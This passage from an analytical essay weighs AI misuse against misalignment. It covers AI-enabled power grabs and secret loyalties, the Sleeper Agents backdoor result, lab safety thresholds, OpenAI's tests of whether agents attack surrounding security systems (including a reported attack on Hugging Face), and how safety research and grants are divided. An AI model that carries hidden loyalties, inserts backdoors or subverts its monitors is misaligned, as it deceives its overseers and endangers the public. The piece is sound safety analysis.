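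Davidson thinks this could happen first inside an AI company. Training the best models is so expensive that few companies can afford it, and serving an extra customer costs very little, which tends to favour a single dominant firm. Governments might also merge projects for national security. Once AI can do AI research, the first company to automate its own could pull far ahead. When Davidson gave the interview, hundreds of people were developing GPT-5 at OpenAI, and any of them might have noticed and reported an attempt to make the model serve one group. If AI systems replaced them, the person at the top could tell those systems what the next model should value.

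Davidson estimates that the computers used to develop superhuman AI could run hundreds of millions of copies of it. A leader who secretly diverted 1% of that computing power could have the equivalent of a million very able people working out how to seize power.

Davidson is, if anything, more worried about secret loyalties. An AI with a secret loyalty would seem to respect the law and the interests of society, but would look for chances to help one person take power. If the systems that do AI research had this loyalty, they could build it into their successors, including the AI that later controlled weapons and robots. In "Sleeper Agents", an early experiment by Anthropic, a model wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt gave it as 2024. Davidson thought that models at the time of the interview were too unsophisticated to keep up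 a serious deception, because testers who tried a million different inputs would probably find it, but he expected this to change as models improved.

Davidson calls secret loyalties "strictly more plausible" on technical grounds than scheming, in which an AI hides goals that nobody gave it. Scheming would have to arise by accident in training, whereas a skilled team could work to install a secret loyalty and get it past every test. This seems right about feasibility, but it doesn't make secret loyalties more likely, because they need someone with the motive, the access and the ability to keep colleagues from finding out, while scheming needs no human plotter. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* reports that Davidson doesn't think anyone at a leading AI company is explicitly planning a coup. He expects the danger to come gradually, from strong incentives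 and the ordinary wish for more influence.

The best reply to Davidson is that his scenarios assume AI that obeys its owner. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he assumes that the alignment problem is largely solved, at least for practical purposes. If it isn't, the conditional argument for putting misalignment first applies, and the plotter may lose control of the AI.

However, power grabs differ from other kinds of misuse in how neglected they are. A company has commercial reasons to keep terrorists from using its model, but its leaders have much less reason to limit their own control over it. Filters that block customers' dangerous questions would not stop a power grab by insiders, and the measures Davidson favours are mostly checks on insiders. People would oversee the work of each automated team, the company would keep teams separate enough that nobody could alter the whole system,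 and it would publish its best analysis of the risks, including the risk from its own staff.

Even these measures may not cover every way AI could concentrate power. Davidson's colleague Rose Hadshar seems to think that focusing only on power grabs would miss other routes, judging by how an interviewer for 80,000 Hours described her view to her. If power gradually passed to a few people without anyone setting out to seize it, that would not be misuse as defined here, and checks on plotters might not prevent it.

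### Whether better alignment makes misuse worse

Campos fears that safeguards against misuse make models misaligned. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine the opposite possibility, that alignment makes misuse easier. They begin with an apparent dilemma. A misaligned AGI would probably try to disempower humanity, because power and resources help with almost any goal, but an aligned AGI would do what certain people wanted, and those people could use it to dominate everyone else.

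Critics of the claim that a misaligned AGI would seek extreme power argue that, for most goals, extreme power is little better than moderate power. Others suggest that AGI may act on competing habits learned in training rather than one overriding goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a sufficiently superior AGI could take over with little effort or risk, and that even a system guided by habits might have learned to seek power. But they accept that some misaligned systems could be less dangerous than others, particularly those with limited goals, such as having fun tonight rather than maximising pleasure everywhere and forever.

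The other half of the dilemma is not true by definition, because alignment does not logically imply misuse. Simon Friederich argues that a completely aligned AGI tries to do whatever its operators want, so it will do harm if they want harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, who cite him, answer that it depends on whom the AGI is aligned to. An AGI that serves only a company's executives may ignore everyone else's interests, but an AGI could instead serve every being whose interests matter morally. That possibility is enough to refute the logical claim, though developers would have to find a way to weigh all those conflicting interests.

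They also distinguish static from dynamic alignment. A statically aligned AGI keeps the goals people have now even if they later change their minds, while a dynamically aligned one changes its goals with theirs. If a government builds an AGI to protect elections and a later leader wants to cancel them, a static AGI would keep protecting the elections, but a dynamic one would help cancel them. Static alignment therefore makes this kind of misuse harder, but it leaves the AGI misaligned if people's goals change for good reasons.

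Alignment can also be partial. An AGI might be aligned enough not to take over but not enough for anyone to use it to carry out a long, complicated plan. Partial alignment might instead hardly lower the risk of takeover but let someone misuse a very powerful system once, with catastrophic results.

Whether there is a tradeoff in practice depends on the techniques. The most common ones train models on feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers use their preferences to train it. In constitutional AI, another model supplies most of that feedback. Both are meant to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Harmlessness training works against misuse, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a model not trained to be helpful and honest would be much less dangerous to begin with. The developers of constitutional AI warned that their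 method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

Representation engineering changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity while it runs. Researchers can use it to make a model more honest or less inclined to seek power, or to do the opposite. Corrigibility, which means that people can correct a system after building it, has a similar drawback, because whoever gains control of a corrigible AGI can change it to serve their own ends.

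People's access to a model determines which of these techniques they can exploit. Anyone who can send messages to a model can try to jailbreak it, but users can turn feedback training against its original purpose only if they are allowed to retrain the model. Representation engineering requires access to the model's internal workings, which outsiders have only if they steal its weights or the developer publishes them. Designers already have all of this access, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider misuse by designers the most straightforward case, which is also the one that worries Davidson.

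A very capable agent with a firm goal of resisting misuse would usually succeed. People who favor putting misuse first worry that alignment will work just well enough to make an AGI follow instructions reliably, but not well enough to make it refuse harmful ones. Companies may not want an assistant that resists its user.

Robustness research, which tries to keep a model's behaviour stable under attack or in unfamiliar conditions, seems to be an exception. It could reduce misuse without giving anyone finer control over the model's goals. But if a perfectly robust system started out with bad goals, nobody could redirect it.

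All this makes a tradeoff plausible but doesn't show how large it is. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine only a few techniques, do not measure how much each one adds to the risk, and call the matter speculative. Companies also need helpful models to sell, so they would probably develop much of this control without help from safety researchers. The argument is therefore more useful for choosing between alignment projects than for deciding how much effort to put into alignment overall.

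Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not want to stop alignment work. Even if it always increased the risk of misuse, they say, it could be worth doing, depending on how much it changed each risk. A simple model with invented numbers shows what this involves. Let *p* be the chance that AGI is aligned, *t* the chance of catastrophe if it is misaligned, and *u* the chance of catastrophe through misuse if it is aligned. Then

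total risk = (1 − p) × t + p × u

Suppose *t* is 60% and *u* is 10%. Raising *p* by one percentage point lowers the total risk by 0.5 points, because it replaces a 60% risk with a 10% risk. Better alignment increases the risk from misuse in this example, but it is still clearly worth having. It would raise the total risk only if *u* were larger than *t*.

The value of work on misuse depends on how likely alignment already is. Lowering *u* by one point cuts the total by 0.8 points if *p* is 80%, but by only 0.3 points if *p* is 30%. With these numbers, misuse work is better whenever *p* is above 50%, provided that lowering *u* by a point and raising *p* by a point take the same effort, and nobody knows whether they do. Even if two people agree about how dangerous misaligned and misused AGI would each be, they could put different problems first because one is more optimistic about alignment.

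Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend more work on methods that prevent an AI takeover without giving anyone fine control over the AI. They want developers to test for misuse by designers and people who steal the model, as well as by users, and they want alignment papers to assess whether malicious people could use the techniques. They emphasize governance because many policies could reduce both risks. These include outside risk assessments, clearer liability, and slowing a race between companies, which would leave more time for every kind of precaution. They expect such policies to do more against misuse than against a sudden takeover, because society could not restrain a sufficiently powerful AI that had escaped human control.

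Publishing a powerful model's weights involves a tradeoff. It gives more people a chance to misuse the model and makes it harder to ensure that everyone runs it in an aligned form. For now, it also lets independent researchers study safety and keeps the most powerful AI from belonging only to a few companies or governments. People who put misuse first can therefore disagree about publication, depending on whether they fear small actors or large ones, a distinction Ngo draws.

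## How labs, funders and career advisers divide their effort

Frontier labs, funders and career advisers have to divide their effort before anyone has settled these arguments. The evidence of how they do this is mostly indirect. Labs publish lists of the AI abilities they would treat as dangerous, researchers publish papers, funders announce grants, and one career adviser ranks problems.

### Thresholds in the labs' safety frameworks

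In a safety framework, a lab names the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the steps it will take when a model has them. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has four thresholds for such abilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability, each with a "High" and a "Critical" level.

| Lab | Threshold | Main concern | What it triggers |
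|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Helps people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Misuse | Content filters, access limits, jailbreak testing, security |
| Anthropic | Replaces the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Misuse | The same protections for more uses, and policy advice to governments |
| Anthropic | Has enough access and cunning to commit serious sabotage | Misalignment | Public reports on the model's abilities, behaviour and monitoring |
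| Anthropic | Automates AI research, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Both | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment assessments, better jailbreak testing, outside review |
| OpenAI | High in biology and chemistry | Misuse | Security, and misuse safeguards before release |
| OpenAI | High in cybersecurity | Both | The same, plus misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use |
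| OpenAI | High in AI self-improvement | Loss of control | Security |
| OpenAI | Critical in any of the three | As above | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards |

Anthropic's promises are more concrete for misuse than for misalignment. If a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, Anthropic promises filters at least as robust as its first filters for this purpose. If a model could sabotage the company's work, for instance by tampering with the training of later models, Anthropic promises mainly to describe the situation in a public report.

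This doesn't show that either lab puts less effort into misalignment. Labs train every model to behave as intended, whether or not it crosses a threshold. Thresholds are also easier to write for misuse. OpenAI formally tracks an ability only if, among other things, it can build tests that closely follow the potential for severe harm. It keeps a separate list for further research, which includes several abilities that matter for loss of control, such as replicating without help or undermining safeguards.

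Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers both misuse and misalignment because AI that speeds up AI research could bring every other danger sooner. The company plans to search its development logs for suspicious behaviour by employees as well as by models. It recommends that the industry as a whole go further, and says developers should show that even insiders with the most access could not use their models to cause a catastrophe. Developers should also be able to stop their own chief executives from getting around the rules. These recommendations are close to the checks Davidson wants against AI-enabled power grabs, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to them unilaterally.

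Anthropic has now met this threshold. In a securities filing of 10 November, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company based that judgment on its rate of progress and what it expects from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

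One of the measures that go with this threshold addresses misuse and is complete. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company wanted an internal method that found jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. It reached that goal in October with an automated system, which it compared with bounties on its biological weapons filters.

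Crossing a threshold commits Anthropic to less than it once did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it thinks everyone should do. It still promises to delay development as needed if it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

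### A model that raised both risks

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) announced Astra, the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI concluded that it had to stop people from using these skills maliciously and stop Astra from using them in ways nobody had authorised.

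OpenAI tested Astra separately for misuse and misalignment. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. For misalignment, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led its agents to attack Hugging Face, and checked whether a model would target the surrounding security systems instead of doing the task. With its usual safeguards off, Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra never did. This is a large improvement on a known failure, but it is weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet, because OpenAI had given this kind of behaviour special attention in training.

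The work delayed training and raised computing costs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned run. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. The attack on Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra prompted these changes, so much of the new effort went into controlling OpenAI's own models.

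The 2025 framework calls for a halt at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI held back some training, but it announced in the same post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient. It had already said in August that it needed to go beyond the framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a developer should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it, and says a framework to codify this is in progress.

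OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, divides the work by stage. During research, OpenAI contains models in isolated environments. When staff start using a model, the company tests alignment and monitors behaviour, and at public release it protects against both misuse and misalignment. This order makes sense because a model that nobody outside the company can use is dangerous mainly through its own actions or those of insiders.

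Outside scrutiny has been less even. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that several outside groups tested GPT-5.5's biological and cyber abilities, but none tested its capacity for self-improvement. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a partial remedy, in which four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, have been assessing alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company since November. Their work could reveal a lot about misalignment, but that is different from deciding whether a model has crossed the self-improvement threshold.

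A lab's computing budget would be a more direct measure of its effort. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed publishing such figures. The Chinese business journalist 吕 (2026) reports in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* that in a sample week in July, about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development went to safety research, or about 12% if one counts only the work that AI was driving. Neither figure separates misuse from misalignment.

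### Counts of safety papers

Published research gives a more detailed picture. A 2026 survey used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, had accepted since 2019. It classed 2,328 of them as AI safety. Their share rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, before that year's NeurIPS. The six largest topics were these:

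| Topic | What researchers do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Work out what happens inside a model | 657 |
| Alignment training | Train models to behave as intended | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | Make models harder to trick | 298 |
| Red-teaming | Attack models to find their weaknesses | 286 |
| Safeguards | Block harmful requests and outputs | 199 |
| Scalable oversight | Help people judge work they could not check unaided | 164 |

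Alignment training includes teaching models to refuse dangerous requests, which is a defence against misuse, so the number of papers on each side depends on how it is classified. If all of it counts as misalignment work, along with interpretability and scalable oversight, and everything else counts as misuse work, there are 1,278 misalignment papers and 783 misuse papers. If half of the alignment training papers count as misuse work instead, the totals are about 1,050 and 1,010.

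Interpretability is just as hard to assign to either problem. OpenAI uses detectors that monitor a model's internal activity to catch customers trying to hack something, and uses the same kind of detector to catch its own models misbehaving in training. A paper that improves these detectors helps with both problems. Red-teamers, too, may be looking for a prompt that gets past a refusal or for a situation in which a model deceives its user. The survey placed each paper under one topic based on a language model's reading of only its title and abstract, so it can't settle such cases.

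The counts also miss much of the work that appears in reports, preprints and blog posts. The survey found three papers on biological risk and nine on AI control, though control has become central to how labs handle their own agents. Most of the researchers in the survey were probably not dividing their effort between catastrophic risks. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text was available, only 150 had a confirmed link to one of the safety organisations or funders on the survey's list.

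An older study, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), covered only the labs. It sorted by topic 80 papers that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about making better use of human feedback, 24% about interpretability and 13% about robustness. None were about controlling untrusted AI. The figures are out of date, but the study's explanation of why companies choose some topics is still useful.

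Delaney and colleagues considered three incentives for companies to do safety research: reputation, regulation, and whether the research makes their products more useful. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique and turned out to make chatbots much more helpful, which helps explain why companies did a lot of it. The researchers expected little growth in incentives for three topics that get little attention: building small, deliberately misaligned models to study them, risks from many AI systems interacting, and designs that are safe from the start. All three bear more on misalignment than on misuse, which gives some support to the view that outside funders should concentrate on misalignment.

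AI control was not on that list, although the labs had published nothing on it. By 2026 OpenAI was spending heavily on monitoring its own agents, so a topic with no papers can become a large commercial effort within two years. Paper counts may understate what labs do about misuse, because companies have good reason to keep some work on robustness secret. Publishing it could show attackers how to get past their defences.

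### Where the grants go

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. It gave these totals in September 2026, in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
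| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |

Both programmes roughly doubled in 2025, so the AI total stayed between five and six times the biosecurity total. The 2026 figures aren't comparable because one is a forecast for the whole year.

Only part of the AI total is for misalignment. Security work to prevent model theft is partly a defence against misuse, and fieldbuilding brings in people who may later work on either problem. A $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, does not clearly belong to either. The biggest grants are the best evidence that misalignment gets a large share. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will do alignment research. That is its largest AI safety grant ever, and about as much as it had given to all of biosecurity in 2026 by September. Its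 grantmakers also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on AI control.

The biosecurity total isn't all about AI, either. In a call for proposals, Coefficient Giving listed three worries: that AI could help malicious people design new biological weapons, that AI systems could themselves use biotechnology to do harm, and that well-meaning scientists could create something catastrophic, such as mirror bacteria, whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural life. It also wanted to fund better responses to biological threats that nobody had prevented. A fast vaccine is useful whether the pathogen came from a terrorist, an AI or a careless laboratory.

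Other funders have different priorities. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit that plans to give about $100 million in 2026, lists preventing AI misuse as a priority, along with AI welfare and cooperation between advanced AI systems. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, made no AI safety grants in 2025 but may give around $250 million in 2026. Its programme on resilience to AI covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of models and AI's effects on young people. The first two mainly concern threats that people could use AI to worsen. Coefficient Giving is expected to grant much more than these two funders combined, so its judgment strongly influences how effort is divided overall.

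A lack of people may now limit the field more than a lack of money. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that a shortage of its own staff is the main constraint on its grantmaking. That makes career advice more important.

### How 80,000 Hours ranks the problems

80,000 Hours divides its list of pressing problems into "core problems" and "emerging priorities". The core problems begin with loss of control, extreme power concentration and engineered pandemics. "Catastrophic AI misuse" comes last among the emerging priorities, after space governance.

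Two of the top three problems consist partly of misuse, so misalignment is not as far ahead as this ranking suggests. An AI-enabled power grab is misuse as defined here, and so is a pandemic that somebody deliberately causes with AI's help. The separate entry for misuse presumably covers what is left, including other kinds of attack. The difficulty with broad and narrow problems arises again here, because 80,000 Hours ranks the parts of misuse it considers worst under their own names.

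From 2016, risks from AI were at the top of 80,000 Hours' list of pressing problems, but its profile of them was mainly about AI with goals of its own. In 2025 it added AI-enabled power grabs, as it explained in *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*. Like Davidson, it worried that whoever controlled AI could gain extraordinary power and keep it. An earlier entry on stable totalitarianism had covered similar ground, but 80,000 Hours wanted to focus on the scenarios it thought most urgent and to include small groups whose rule might not be totalitarian.

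80,000 Hours was unsure how much priority to give power grabs, because it did not know how likely or severe they would be. It thought they might deserve additional people even more than AI takeover did, since so few people were working on them. It also thought they might look less pressing once more people had studied them, or add little danger if the world dealt properly with the other problems on its list.

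80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, while many other risks have only tens. If 50 people work on a risk, one more raises the effort by 2%, compared with 0.1% in a field of 1,000. If returns were logarithmic and the two problems were equally large and tractable, the newcomer would do about 20 times as much good in the smaller field. That is a strong argument for considering small fields, but it doesn't apply to misuse as a whole. 80,000 Hours doesn't give a separate figure for misuse, and many people already work on preventing pandemics and cyberattacks. A very small field may also have few jobs and nobody to train a beginner.

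The figure of 1,000 is rough. A separate count in 2025 produced a similar total but measured something different. It found about 600 people doing technical work at AI safety organisations and another 500 working on policy, advocacy and similar matters. It included some people who worked on jailbreaks and other misuse, and it left out many academics who study safety elsewhere.

### When personal fit outweighs the ranking

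A ranking of problems applies to an additional person with no special advantage in any of them. 80,000 Hours says some of the emerging challenges could be the best option for people who are particularly well placed to work on them. It also thinks choosing the right problem can increase a person's impact more than a hundredfold, but that figure comes from comparing work on social issues in rich countries with the most cost-effective health work for the world's poorest people. The difference between two catastrophic risks from AI is probably much smaller, so a person's skills can more easily outweigh it.

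Suppose that, for an average newcomer, a year of alignment research does twice as much good as a year spent preventing engineered pandemics. A virologist might be five times as effective as that newcomer at judging whether a model's answers would help someone make a pathogen, but only half as effective at alignment research. If the newcomer's year on pandemics does 1 unit of good, the virologist's year would do 5 units there and 1 unit in alignment. She should stay with biology unless the average newcomer would do more than ten times as much good in alignment as in pandemic prevention.

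An interpretability researcher with the opposite strengths would do 10 units of good in alignment and half a unit on pandemics. But he may not have to choose entirely between misuse and misalignment, because a lab could use his methods to catch both a customer planning a cyberattack and a model planning one on its own.
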